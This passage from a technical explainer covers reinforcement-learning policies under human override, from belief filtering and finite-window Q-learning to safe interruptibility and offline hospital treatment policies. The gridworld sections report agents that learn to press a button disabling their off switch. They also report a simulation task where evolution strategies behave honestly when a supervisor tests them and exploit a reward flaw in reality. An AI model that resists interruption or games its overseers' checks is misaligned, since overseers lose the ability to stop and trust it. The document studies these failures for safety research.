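For most recurrent policies, nobody can fill in such a table. The networks of Lambrechts and colleagues learn action values directly and do not separately predict the next reward or hidden state, so training does not produce an ε or a δ. Subramanian and colleagues note that recurrent networks do well on standard tests but have no guarantees on the approximation.

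### How fast a wrong belief fades

A belief can be wrong after an override because the log was incomplete or the summary left something out, but later observations may correct it. *Filter stability* means that two different starting beliefs grow closer over time when updated on the same actions and observations.

A standard sufficient condition for it uses two numbers, known as Dobrushin coefficients. The overlap between two distributions is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The coefficient δ(T) is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action, and δ(O) is the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of any two states. These coefficients are unrelated to the prediction error δ in the previous bound.

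During a transition, the total variation distance between two beliefs shrinks at least by the factor 1 − δ(T), because part of the next state's distribution is the same wherever the system started. The observation can move the beliefs apart again. Bayes' rule divides each belief by its own probability of the observation, and if the two beliefs give that observation different probabilities, this adds to the distance. On average, the distance grows at most by the factor 2 − δ(O). For a full step, the expected distance is therefore multiplied by at most

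(1 − δ(T)) · (2 − δ(O))

If this product is below 1, a wrong belief fades exponentially. Suppose the tiger changed rooms with probability 0.3 at every step. Then δ(T) would be 0.6 and δ(O) would be 0.3, so the product would be 0.4 · 1.7 = 0.68. Even the largest possible error, a distance of 2, would fall to at most 0.04 on average after ten steps.

In the original problem, the tiger stays where it is while the agent listens. Two different starting states then have no next state in common, so δ(T) is 0 and the product is 1.7. The condition does not apply, so it does not guarantee that an error will fade.

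A direct calculation shows that the error still fades. Suppose the correct belief is 0.5 but the tracker has reached 0.970, as it can after an unlogged opening. If the agent only listens from then on, the average gap between the two probabilities falls from 0.47 to 0.42 after one sound, 0.31 after two, 0.21 after three and 0.15 after four. The sounds eventually outweigh any starting belief that leaves both doors possible. But at a tracked belief of 0.970, the policy opens a door immediately, before the error can fade, at a loss of 45.97.

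In the T-Maze, an error about the sign persists. The treasure never moves and the corridor squares all look the same, so a tracker that has the wrong direction at the second square still has it at the junction. This also makes the maze a good test of memory, because a network has to preserve one bit over 50 or 100 steps. A network that can do that will preserve a wrong bit just as long, so the goal of making memories last conflicts to some extent with the goal of making errors fade quickly.

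### Q-learning with a finite window

Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, connect filter stability to the loss from using a finite window. They describe the current belief as a function of the belief N steps ago and the actions and observations since then. A finite-window policy has only those actions and observations, and it acts as if the belief N steps ago were a fixed distribution π*.

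The error from this substitution depends on how well N steps of shared evidence make up for a wrong start. Kara and Yüksel write L_t for the expected total variation distance between the true belief and the one computed from π*, after both have gone through the same N steps from time t. They take the largest such value over all policies that might choose the actions. If each step costs at most C, the best policy for the simplified model then loses at most

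(2C / (1 − γ)) · Σ_t γᵗ L_t

compared with the optimal policy for the real one. Their result allows any other policy to choose the actions in the first window. An operator without private information can therefore supply that window and hand over, and the bound still holds on average, provided the window contains the executed actions.

Kara and Yüksel also prove that *Q-learning*, a simple learning method, finds this policy. Q-learning keeps a table with one value for every combination of window and action. After each step, it moves the current entry towards the observed cost plus the discounted value of the best entry for the next window. The usual convergence proofs require the next window to depend only on the current window and action, but here it also depends on the hidden state. They show that the table still converges if the hidden state process mixes well enough during exploration,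 and that it converges to the solution of the model with π*. When the filter is exponentially stable, the remaining loss shrinks exponentially as the window gets longer.

The window may still have to be impractically long. In the example of the tiger that changes rooms, the product is 0.68. If the costs are rescaled so that C is 1, and γ = 0.95, the total cost can be at most 20. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1, L_t must be at most 0.00125. The distance starts at no more than 2, so this requires a window of 20 steps. With two possible sounds and three possible actions, there are about 7 quadrillion such windows, and Q-learning would need to visit each of them many times. A much shorter window might work well, but the guarantee would not cover it.

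In the T-Maze, a long enough delay pushes the sign out of any finite window. Suppose the corridor has 50 squares and the window covers 50 steps. An agent that walks straight to the junction arrives with the sign just inside its window and turns the correct way for a reward of 4. If an operator instead orders it to go right once more at the junction, it hits the wall. An agent with perfect memory would lose 0.18 from the collision and the one-step delay, at a discount factor of 0.98. But the extra step also pushes the sign out of this agent's window, so it has to guess. Its expected reward at the junction falls from 4 to 1.95, which adds a loss of 2.01 after discounting. Going back to read the sign would take 100 steps and reduce the value of the treasure to about 0.5, so guessing is the better option.

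Without the operator, the policy turns the right way every time, so no fault would show up. A window of 60 steps would tolerate a delay of ten steps but not eleven. A recurrent network has no such fixed limit, and the networks of Lambrechts and colleagues had to cope with delays from exploration during training. Resetting the hidden state when the operator hands back control would erase the network's memory of the sign, just as the short window does.

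The fixed distribution π* can also cause errors when an operator parks the robot somewhere it rarely goes and keeps it there for longer than the window. The belief at the start of the window is then far from π*, and if the observations in the window do not reveal the robot's position, the learned table gives values for the wrong place.

### When training settles on a worse policy than it could

Kara and Yüksel's result is about a method that converges to the right solution of a simplified problem. A different method can settle on a poor policy even when a good one is available. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, studies a case simple enough to calculate exactly.

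A controller observes a quantity v and can push it up or down with a force u. A second quantity z, which the controller can't observe, also pushes v. The penalty increases with v² and u², so the controller has to keep v near zero without pushing too hard. It has no memory. It applies u = −kv and learns only the *gain* k, which determines how strongly it reacts.

The best controller with full memory estimates z from the history and has an average cost of 0.1989. The best memoryless controller has a gain of 1.649 and an average cost of 0.2196, which is 10.4 percent higher, so lack of memory does little harm by itself.

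Gözel then analyses *actor-critic* learning, in which a critic estimates values and an actor uses these estimates to adjust the policy. On average, the adjustments stop only at a gain of 24.79, where the cost is 0.2964, or 35 percent above that of the best memoryless controller.

The critic causes the difference. In the long run, z on average restores exactly as much movement in v as the controller removes, so v stays away from zero for longer than expected from the controller's pushes alone. The critic has no term for z, so it can account for this persistence only by assigning a very high cost to large values of v. The true value function given v rises as 1.11v², while the critic at the best gain estimates 16.7v². The actor therefore pushes harder, until the cost of pushing balances the exaggerated cost of v. The form of the critic's value function is correct, so a more flexible one would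 not remove the error.

The 35 percent figure describes the point where the expected adjustment is zero, and Gözel doesn't claim that training runs converge there. Six runs that started at the best gain all moved away from it and had reached a gain of 4.82 after 1.2 million steps.

Looking further ahead reduces the excess cost. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how many steps of observed cost the system uses before it relies on the critic's estimate. The excess hardly changes up to λ = 0.95 (about 19 steps), then nearly disappears by λ = 0.99 (about 80 steps). In the cases Gözel calculated, half of the excess is gone when the lookahead is roughly 2 to 3.5 times the time z takes to change substantially.

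Gözel also trained deep networks on the task with a standard algorithm for ten million steps, with five runs per setting. Some networks received only the current v, and others received the last 32 values. The table gives the calculated cost and the median cost of the trained networks.

| λ | Calculated, no memory | Trained, current v only | Trained, last 32 values of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2921 | 0.3175 | 0.3165 |
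| 0.99 | 0.2229 | 0.2338 | 0.2265 |

The window made almost no difference at λ = 0.9, and no network did better than the best memoryless controller. According to Gözel, 32 values are enough to estimate z, so the information was available, but the networks did not learn to use it. The window did help in an earlier implementation, so this result may depend on implementation details.

The window held only observations, not the forces applied. If an operator pushed v, such a network could not tell the push from the effect of z, just as a recurrent network without an action input can't tell that someone else has steered. A window that included executed actions might also be easier to learn from, because exploration adds random forces that a network can't identify from observations alone.

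The critic's error also distorts the estimate of how much an override adds to the future cost. Suppose an operator's action leaves v at 0.5 instead of 0. Judged on v alone, this adds about 0.28 under the best memoryless policy, but the critic's estimate is 4.2. A display that used the critic's values would exaggerate the harm from almost every intervention by a factor of 15.

The learned policy can cause that harm. Suppose that the operator leaves v at 1 and hands back control. If we ignore the influence of v on z, the best memoryless controller brings v back at an additional cost of about 1.2. Gözel's deep-network runs at λ = 0.9 that settled into strong reactions ended with a typical gain of 20.4. At that gain, the controller removes almost the whole displacement in a single step with a very large push, at an additional cost of about 21. In ordinary operation, v rarely strays far from zero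 and the cost at this gain is only about a third higher than at the best one, but after an override the additional cost of recovery is about 18 times that of the best controller.

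## The off-switch gridworld: policies trained while people interrupt them

In the cases so far, designers finished computing or training the policy before anyone overrode it. Many systems instead learn while people supervise them, so every stop becomes part of the data from which they learn values. Such a system may learn where people tend to stop it and plan its route accordingly.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of policies trained while people interrupt them. An agent crosses a warehouse, drawn as a grid, to reach a goal worth 50 points. Each step has a reward of −1, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. The route passes through a narrow corridor where supervisors often have to stop the agent so that it doesn't run into workers. On one square of the corridor, there is a 50 percent chance that they hold the agent there until the run ends. The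 agent can disable this interruption by taking a detour to step on a button.

Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour over the button adds 4. The direct route earns 40 if nobody stops the agent and −100 if somebody does, an average of −30. The detour earns 36 every time. An agent that maximizes reward therefore presses the button, although the designers want it to be indifferent to interruptions.

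Leike and colleagues trained two deep learning algorithms on this task. A2C, an actor-critic method, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an extension of deep Q-learning, did not. A2C is *on-policy*, meaning it learns from the behaviour of its current policy, while Rainbow is *off-policy*, so it can learn about the best policy while following another. Later work showed that this difference does not explain the result, although it had seemed to.

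### Interrupting a learner

The gridworld tests whether a learning agent is *safely interruptible*, a property Orseau and Armstrong (2016) define in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. When a supervisor presses the stop button, an interruption policy chooses the actions in place of the agent's own policy. The agent is safely interruptible if, despite these interruptions, its own policy converges to one that would be optimal if nobody interrupted it again.

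Their example is a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it indoors. A robot that treats these interruptions as part of its task may learn to stay inside, even though its designers consider the outside work more important.

Safe interruptibility is trivial for a finished policy. An override in the tiger problem changes the belief but not the policy, so the policy can't learn to avoid overrides. Orseau and Armstrong place the difficulty in agents that keep learning. Interrupting such an agent also changes the data it learns from, which can change its decisions in runs that nobody interrupts. Safe interruptibility concerns which policy the training produces, unlike optimal continuation, which concerns what a given policy does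 after an override.

Their guarantee for Q-learning depends on the agent ignoring some stop commands during training, which is a drawback in practice. The agent has to try every action in every state infinitely often, and it can't do that if supervisors always stop it in the same place. In one version of the proof, the probability of obeying at step t is 1 − c/log t, with c between 0 and 1. If c is 1, the agent still ignores about 7 percent of stop commands after a million steps. This schedule is sufficient for the proof, but the agent may not need to ignore so many commands.

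### Four objectives that interruptions separate

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the fully observable Markov decision process by adding P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call the result a *modified-action Markov decision process*. The agent's own policy π is the *virtual policy*, and the distribution of executed actions is the *empirical policy*. Because P_A may depend on the whole of π, it can represent a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it act, as well as one who only replaces single actions.

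Without modifications, several common learning objectives lead to the same optimal policy. With modifications, they can lead to different ones:

- Reward maximisation compares whole policies by the total reward they earn with the interruptions in place. Evolution strategies, which try out many variations of a policy, work this way.
- Bellman optimality requires Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s' | s, a) max_a' Q(s',a'). This is the objective of Q-learning.
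- Virtual policy value replaces the maximum with the average of Q(s',a') over actions a' drawn from π.
- Empirical policy value draws a' from P_A instead, so it uses the actions that supervisors actually let through.

Under each of the three objectives that use Q, the policy takes the action with the highest Q.

The Bellman-optimal policy ignores interruptions because its equation does not contain P_A and is therefore identical to the equation for the same problem without interruptions. That equation has only one solution, Q*, and the policy that maximizes Q* is optimal when nobody interferes.

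The same argument applies to virtual policy value, because it also omits P_A and a policy that is best on its own values is optimal. The algorithm for this objective, Virtual Sarsa, is on-policy, yet it ignores interruptions just as off-policy Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but both adapt to interruptions, in different ways. Whether an algorithm adapts depends on whether P_A affects the quantity it learns.

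Empirical Sarsa accounts for interruptions at later steps but treats its current action as certain to be carried out. It therefore avoids places where supervisors would stop it, but does not disguise its actions from them. Reward maximisation can lead to both avoidance and disguise.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to Q* if every action occurs infinitely often in every state. Empirical Sarsa converges only if its equations have a solution, and sometimes they have none. In one example, action 1 has a value of 2, and a third action has a value of at least 2.8 unless the policy always chooses it. If it does, the supervisor substitutes a bad action and the value drops to −0.8. The equations have no solution in this example because no policy is best according to its own values.

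### What the trained agents did

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on the off-switch gridworld and on two other tasks. In the whisky task, also from Leike and colleagues, the agent can earn a small bonus by drinking from a flask on its way to the goal, but random actions then replace 90 percent of its choices.

In the simulation task, the agent chooses whether to do a job for real or in a simulator, and gets the opposite of its choice 10 percent of the time. Honest work earns 2 in reality and 0 in the simulator, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 3 in reality and 1 in the simulator. Before any real job, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulator. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real job and the agent gets a reward of −3.

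Each algorithm learned the same policy in the simulation task in all 100 training runs. The last column gives the average reward that follows from these policies and the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Type | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Simulation task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | off-policy | no | yes | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | on-policy | no | yes | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | on-policy | yes | no | 0.6 |
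| Evolution strategies | on-policy | yes | no | 2.7 |

An honest agent would earn 1.8. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa choose the real job and try to cheat in both the simulator and reality, so the supervisor nearly always catches them. Empirical Sarsa expects to be caught and cheats in the simulator instead. Evolution strategies find a policy that is honest in the simulator and cheats in reality. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning's low-scoring policy may be preferable, because the supervisor can see from it that the reward is flawed.

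No algorithm behaves as the designers want in both gridworlds, because an algorithm that accounts for altered actions avoids the whisky but also disables the off switch. The off-switch result for Virtual Sarsa is less certain than the others because individual runs switched between strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this switching to a fixed learning rate.

Another experiment shows that the four objectives do not cover every algorithm. The agent chooses among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but the supervisor tends to execute the action to which the policy assigns the lowest probability. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa, which do not account for the supervisor, always choose the best action and earn −0.46 on average. Evolution strategies put 65 percent of the probability on the worst action and earn 0.55. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, earns −0.54, less than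 Q-learning and Sarsa. The theorems do not directly cover A2C either, because it belongs to the same family as REINFORCE.

### How the training data record an interruption

Rainbow ignored the off switch only after Leike and colleagues changed their program. When supervisors hold the agent on the interruption square, the agent proposes "left" but the executed action is "up". The update has to use "up", because if it used "left", Rainbow would learn that going left from this square often leaves it where it is, and the interruption would become part of the transition probabilities T.

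Designers can also record the proposed action on purpose. In the whisky task, Q-learning then treats the random actions as an effect of drinking and learns to avoid the flask. This requires the modification to depend only on the state and the proposed action.

The way the data record a stop can also affect the values. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes experiments in which an expert could stop a policy during fine-tuning. When the training data recorded each stop as the end of the task, the policy learned to avoid interventions even though they carried no penalty, and its success rate collapsed. An update at the end of a task adds no future reward, so if an agent in the gridworld is 5 steps from the goal, a stop recorded this way appears to lose the remaining 45 points. In a task with only penalties ahead, the same error would presumably make stops attractive.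 The paper therefore recommends not marking interventions as terminal in the data.

### Overrides that a policy could have planned for

A policy that ignores overrides has no reason to avoid them, but it also doesn't plan for them, which lowers its reward if overrides are frequent and predictable.

Orseau and Armstrong give a small example with a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to state 2 for a reward of 1. In state 2, it can earn another 1, but it earns 0 if a supervisor interrupts. Suppose it returns to state 1 in either case. Without interruptions, moving back and forth is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If supervisors interrupt in state 2 with probability θ, moving is worth 2 − 2θ/3, so staying is better when θ exceeds 0.3.

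Q-learning keeps moving at every θ. At θ = 1, moving is worth 1.33, 0.47 less than staying. A policy planned for frequent interruptions avoids them by staying in state 1, where nobody interrupts it. If supervisors stop interrupting, this policy earns 0.2 less than it would by moving.

The loss is larger in the tiger problem, where the impatient operator reduced the optimal policy's reward from 19.37 to −73.59 by ordering the agent to open a door after the first sound of every round. Suppose the agent may also wait for a reward of −0.5 per step, and waiting does not provoke the order. A policy that anticipates the operator never listens, because listening leads to a forced opening. It waits forever and earns −10, which is 63.59 more than the optimal policy earns under the same operator. If the operator leaves, the waiting policy still earns −10, which is 29.37 less than the optimal policy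 earns.

Whether a policy should anticipate overrides therefore depends on their purpose. Designers can safely include a gate that closes every evening in the transition function T, because they want the robot to plan around it. They should keep an emergency stop out of the value estimates, even if this loses some reward, because a policy that plans for the stop may learn to prevent it.

### Interruptions and imperfect memory

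The proof for the Bellman-optimal policy assumes that the agent sees the state. If the tiger problem's conditions on the log and the operator's information hold, the proof also works for exact beliefs, because the Bellman equation on beliefs does not contain P_A either. Interruptions then change how often each belief occurs, but not its value. Learning these values from experience is harder, because no agent can visit every belief repeatedly.

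With a finite window, interruptions can change the values too. In the simplified model of Kara and Yüksel, to which Q-learning converges, the values satisfy this equation, written here with rewards instead of costs:

Q(I,a) = R*(I,a) + γ Σ_I' P*(I' | I, a) max_a' Q(I',a')

I is the current window and I' the next one. R* is the average reward for action a after window I, and P* gives the probabilities of the next window. The maximum still does not depend on who chose the later actions. But R* and P* are averages over hidden states, and they depend on π*, the fixed distribution assumed at the start of the window, which is the hidden state's long-run distribution under the policy that gathered the data. If people interrupted during training, the executed actions include theirs, so the interruptions affect π* and therefore the values.

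Suppose a robot moves between two corridors that look the same to it. Driving fast earns 1 in the west corridor and −2 in the east one, where people walk. Driving slowly earns 0 in both. After either action, the robot moves to the other corridor with probability 0.1. It can also return to its base in the west corridor, for a reward of −1. The robot has no memory, so Q-learning gives each action a single value.

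In training, the robot tries actions at random, and 2 percent of them are returns to base. The table compares this with training in which operators order extra returns, which raises the share to 20 percent. The operators give these orders at random, without knowing which corridor the robot is in.

| Returns in training | Time in the east corridor | Average reward for driving fast | Learned policy |
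|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 45 percent | −0.36 | drive slowly |
| 20 percent | 22 percent | +0.33 | drive fast |

Once the operators leave, the robot that learned to drive fast spends half its time in the east corridor and earns −0.5 per step. The operators' orders made this harmful policy look good, even though the log is correct and the operators had no private information. The orders would not have changed the values of exact beliefs.

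Longer memory reduces the effect. If a window covers the last three actions and none of them was a return, the estimated probability of the east corridor rises to 36 percent, even with the operators' data. Driving slowly then correctly comes out as the better choice. The corridor problem has a stable filter because every step without a return reduces the influence of π* by 20 percent. Kara and Yüksel's bound on the lost reward holds for any π*, so it also limits the harm from this leakage. In a problem like the T-Maze, where an early error never fades, a longer window may not help.

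What Q-learning learns can also depend on how the data were gathered when the agent uses forms of memory other than windows. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) analyses Q-learning with more general forms of memory, and its convergence conditions involve the long-run distribution under the policy that gathers the data. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) tests a variant on a problem with four hidden states and two observations. In 25 runs, the values converged to the limit the theory predicts, which depends on the exploration policy. Off-policy learning is therefore not enough for safe interruptibility when memory is imperfect.

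### Several learners at once

Another agent's action can have the same effect as a hidden state. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is close behind. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Adam can still brake, but he is now afraid to, even on a snowy road.

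El Mhamdi and colleagues define *dynamic safe interruptibility* for several agents that learn together. It requires that every agent keep exploring and that each update, given the current values, state and action, not depend on the probability of interruption. It does not require convergence to an optimal policy, because each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies. El Mhamdi and colleagues assume that all agents see the full state.

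Q-learning meets this requirement if every agent observes the others' actions, but not if each agent records only its own. In the paper's counterexample, two agents each earn a reward of 1 if they choose the same number, 0 or 1, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1 and explores at random 10 percent of the time. If the first agent plays 0, they match 5 percent of the time. If interruptions force the second agent to play 1 in 90 percent of rounds, they match only 0.5 percent of the time. The first agent can't see why they match less often, so it learns a lower value for playing 0.

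El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by discarding every step at which anyone interrupted any agent, which requires signalling each interruption to all agents. In their model, interruptions do not depend on the step's outcome, so discarding these steps does not bias the remaining data. If the agents instead discarded every step that led to a particular state, they would learn that the state was unreachable.

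In the two-corridor problem, discarding the orders would not help. An ordered return leaves the robot in the west corridor for some time, so only 22 percent of the remaining steps would still come from the east corridor. The designers would also have to discard the steps after each return until its effect has faded. Discarding ten steps after each return would leave only 11 percent of the data. El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest a less drastic version for neural networks, which is to train more often on experiences that come long after the last interruption.

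### Indifference to overrides and recovery from them

A policy can be indifferent to interruptions and still perform badly after one. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends the modified-action model to partial observability and applies it to a simulated drone. The drone has to reach a destination among moving aircraft, whose positions it receives late, intermittently or not at all. A pilot or a safety system can temporarily replace the turn commands from the drone's recurrent policy, which then resumes control.

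The policy's input includes the two most recent executed turn commands, so it has some record of what the pilot did. Interruptions still made it harder to recover information about the task from the network's hidden state and increased the risk of a collision after the policy resumed. Conrad and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which the altered memory leads to different turns, which bring the drone into situations that alter the memory further.

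They tested three networks that also take the interruption into account, through separate input streams, a dedicated memory or a gate on information about the surroundings. Compared with the standard recurrent network, the best of them had 74 percent fewer collisions after an interruption and 69 percent fewer mission failures caused by interruptions, and it performed no worse in uninterrupted flight. The simulation controls one drone at constant speed in a horizontal plane, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to real aircraft.

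## Hospital treatment policies: values learned from records of clinicians' choices

The drone's policy and the gridworld agents learned by acting in simulations, where a bad action harms nobody. Because a hospital can't let a program experiment on patients, researchers train treatment policies *offline*, from records of what clinicians did and how their patients fared. The trained policy recommends a drug or a dose, and a clinician may overrule it.

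Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that an "action" in clinicians' records may be an order for a drug rather than its delivery. The log may therefore not contain the executed action, the same fault that lowered the tiger agent's reward by 21.84.

### Where the records are thin

The values from a planner like SARSOP are most reliable along its own preferred path, and an override leads away from that path. By contrast, values learned from hospital records are most reliable for the treatments clinicians often chose, and a clinician who overrides the policy may be returning to one of those. The learned policy may prefer treatments that clinicians seldom gave. Zhao points out that a policy may recommend rare actions where the data support them least.

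Suppose a treatment takes five daily decisions, the records cover 45,000 patients, and clinicians made the policy's preferred choice 10 percent of the time on each day. The expected number of patients who received that choice on all five days is 0.45. If a clinician overrides the first decision with the usual treatment and the policy makes the other four, the expected number of matching records is 4.5. If the clinician makes all five decisions as usual, all 45,000 records can be used to estimate the outcome.

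Because the records come from clinicians' choices, the hospital has the most evidence about what happens when a clinician overrides the policy and then continues ordinary care, and the least about what happens when the policy's own plan is followed. Both terms of V* − Q*, the value lost by an override, are uncertain because both are calculated on the assumption that the policy makes all later decisions.

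Methods based on the Bellman equation use more of the records by joining one patient's first day to another patient's second, so they can learn from the about 4,500 patients who received the preferred choice on a given day. But the joined patients have to be alike in everything that matters, including anything that wasn't recorded.

Hospital records can contain few cases in which clinicians chose the treatment a learned policy would choose. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies on records of 44,894 patients from a Korean stroke registry, with six possible drug treatments. Clinicians gave the most common treatment to 58.9 percent of patients and the rarest to 1.7 percent. *Importance sampling* evaluates a policy from records by giving more weight to patients who received the treatment the policy would have chosen. In this study, it left an effective sample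 of 0.21 percent of the patients.

Sparse data also make a policy look better than it is, because the highest of several uncertain estimates is often too high. Rhee compared estimates of improvement taken directly from the learned action values with estimates from *fitted Q-evaluation*, which fits a separate value function to the finished policy. Over about 450 training runs, the direct estimates were 5 to 131 times larger.

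Some offline methods, such as conservative Q-learning, lower the values of actions that are rare in the data. This keeps the policy closer to what clinicians do, but it adds no evidence about the rare actions. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes a coefficient that measures how well the records cover the situations a new policy would produce. If the coefficient is infinite, as it is when the policy relies on a treatment that never appears in the records, no method can reliably improve on current practice without further assumptions.

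### A better drug that looks harmful

More records would fix thin coverage but not *unmeasured confounding*, in which something nobody recorded influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients whose records look the same, half look sicker at the bedside, and clinicians give those patients the stronger of two drugs more often.

| How the patient looks | Patients | Share given the stronger drug | Survival on the standard drug | Survival on the stronger drug |
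|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 500 | 20 percent | 90 percent | 95 percent |
| Sicker | 500 | 80 percent | 50 percent | 60 percent |

The stronger drug is better for both groups. But 400 of the 500 patients who received it looked sicker, and only 67 percent of those 500 survived, compared with 82 percent on the standard drug. A policy trained on these records recommends the standard drug to everyone, and overriding it with the stronger drug is estimated to lower survival by 15 percentage points. The override actually raises survival by 7.5 points for an average patient, and by 9 points for the mix of patients to whom clinicians give the stronger drug.

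The error can persist after the hospital installs the policy. Suppose the policy recommends the standard drug to all patients, and clinicians override it for 80 percent of the sicker-looking patients and 20 percent of the others. Survival is then 67 percent after an override and 82 percent otherwise. An audit comparing the two figures would suggest that overrides cause deaths, although every override raised the patient's chance of survival. Retraining the policy on the new records would make its mistake look better supported.

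An agent that learns from its own experiments avoids this problem because it has observed whatever determined its choices. In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) use the term *observation-equivalence* for the condition that the learner sees the same signals as whoever chose the actions. This condition fails for hospital records, as it did for the recordings in the prize-or-frog game, because clinicians nearly always see something at the bedside that isn't in the record.

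Confounding can make the clinicians' stronger treatment look bad, but it may instead make the learned policy look better than it is. In the stroke registry, the reward depended mainly on disability three months later, on a scale from 0 to 6. One version of the reward gave the learned policy an advantage over physicians of 0.0101, with a 95 percent interval from 0.006 to 0.014. The gain was small, since one point on the disability scale corresponds to 0.167, but it appeared real and passed a standard test for unrecorded causes. Rhee then subtracted the disability predictable at admission, before treatment, from the reward. The advantage fell to 0.0025, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.007.

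Rhee concludes that the reward had mostly measured how ill patients were on arrival, but this explanation may be incomplete. If the evaluation were exact, subtracting a number fixed at admission would lower every policy's value equally and leave the difference between two policies unchanged. The drop in that difference therefore suggests errors in the fitted values, although the adjusted reward also omitted a penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery. Under either explanation, an interval that excluded zero was misleading.

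### What the clinician meant to do

In the two-drug example, the clinician's choice reflects how sick the patient looks, which the record does not show. A policy could use this information if it were given the clinician's intended choice before making its own recommendation.

| Clinician intends | Survival if given the standard drug | Survival if given the stronger drug |
|---|---|---|
| Standard drug | 82 percent | 88 percent |
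| Stronger drug | 58 percent | 67 percent |

Ordinary records contain only the survival figures of 82 and 67, where the treatment given matches the clinician's intention, and comparing those two is misleading. The valid comparisons are between treatments within each row, where the stronger drug improves survival by 9 points for patients the clinician intended it for and by 6 points for the others. If the drug's side effects were as bad as losing 8 points of survival, the best policy would give it only to the patients for whom the clinician intended it.

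Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) prove in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* that a hospital can do without the clinician, with no loss in performance, if an agent knows the exact probabilities of all outcomes and observes everything the clinician's decisions depend on. If those decisions also depend on something the agent doesn't observe, the agent may do better when given the clinician's intended action as an input, and an optimal agent never does worse with it.

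One example shows that a physician's advice can help an agent even when the advice is bad. The physician sees a patient's hormone level, mood and wealth, while the agent sees only the hormone level. Both drug options give the agent the same chance of a healthy result, 55 percent at a low hormone level and 45 percent at a high one. The physician combines the three facts in the worst possible way, so her choices succeed only 25 percent of the time at a low level and 15 percent at a high one. An agent that is told her intended choice and always does the opposite succeeds 85 and 75 percent of the time, respectively. In simulation, the average success rate was 19 percent for the physician, 50 percent for the agent alone and 79 percent for the agent that used her intention.

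An agent that always reverses the physician is fragile. If she corrected her mistake, the agent would turn her good decisions into bad ones until somebody updated its model of her. The example also draws mood and wealth anew at every visit, so only her latest intention matters. If mood and wealth persisted, the agent would have to keep a belief about them and treat each intention as an observation, much as the agents in Tag treated suggestions.

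Asking the physician for her intention takes up her time. When Zhang and Bareinboim limited the agent to using her intention at most half the time, it kept 46 percent of the benefit. When they lowered the limit to a tenth of the time, it kept 11 percent.

To fill in the two missing cells of the table, somebody has to record which treatment was intended and then sometimes, at random, give the other one. Existing records can supply the other two cells. In the simulation, an agent that started with 5,000 recorded samples converged after 2 episodes instead of 25.

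### Deferring now or later

A clinician with many patients may not notice when an override is needed. In *learning to defer*, the program decides when to hand a decision to the clinician. Most such methods consider one decision at a time and defer when the program's immediate prediction seems unreliable. This can be too late in a long treatment, because a drug that works well this month may leave the patient with a resistant infection next year.

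Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, instead compare deferring now with deferring one step later. Write V_policy for the expected total reward if the policy makes the present decision, V_clinician for the same if the clinician makes it, and c for the cost of the clinician's time. Both values allow for further handovers later on. The program defers when

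P(V_policy < V_clinician − c) > τ

The probability reflects uncertainty about the patient's dynamics. The method uses the records to calculate a distribution over possible transition probabilities and rewards, separately for each time step because the dynamics may change. It draws K complete models from this distribution and works backwards through each from the last step. If deferring is better by more than c in 70 of 100 models, the estimated probability is 0.7, and the program defers if the threshold τ is below 0.7.

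The method's advantage over one-step deferral is clearest in a synthetic task with eight states. State 6 has a reward of −5 and the others have +1. The policy makes its mistakes in states 2, 3 and 4, where the reward is still +1 but a wrong action makes state 6 more likely. With c set to zero, the sequential method defers in those three states, while the one-step version defers only once the patient is in state 6.

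Joshi and colleagues also used records of 32,960 people with HIV and a diabetes simulator in which the patient's metabolism changes during the day. In the first HIV study, deferring meant switching to the second-line therapy in medical guidelines. In the second, it meant using a therapy that clinicians suggested for one subtype of the virus. The table gives the average total reward, with the share of decisions deferred in brackets.

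| Task | Policy alone | Expert alone | One-step deferral | Sequential deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −1.8 | 5.5 | 5.6 (100 percent) | 8.0 (51 percent) |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.8 (41 percent) | 36.9 (40 percent) |
| HIV, first study | 5.8 | 14.1 | 9.7 (53 percent) | 14.8 (34 percent) |
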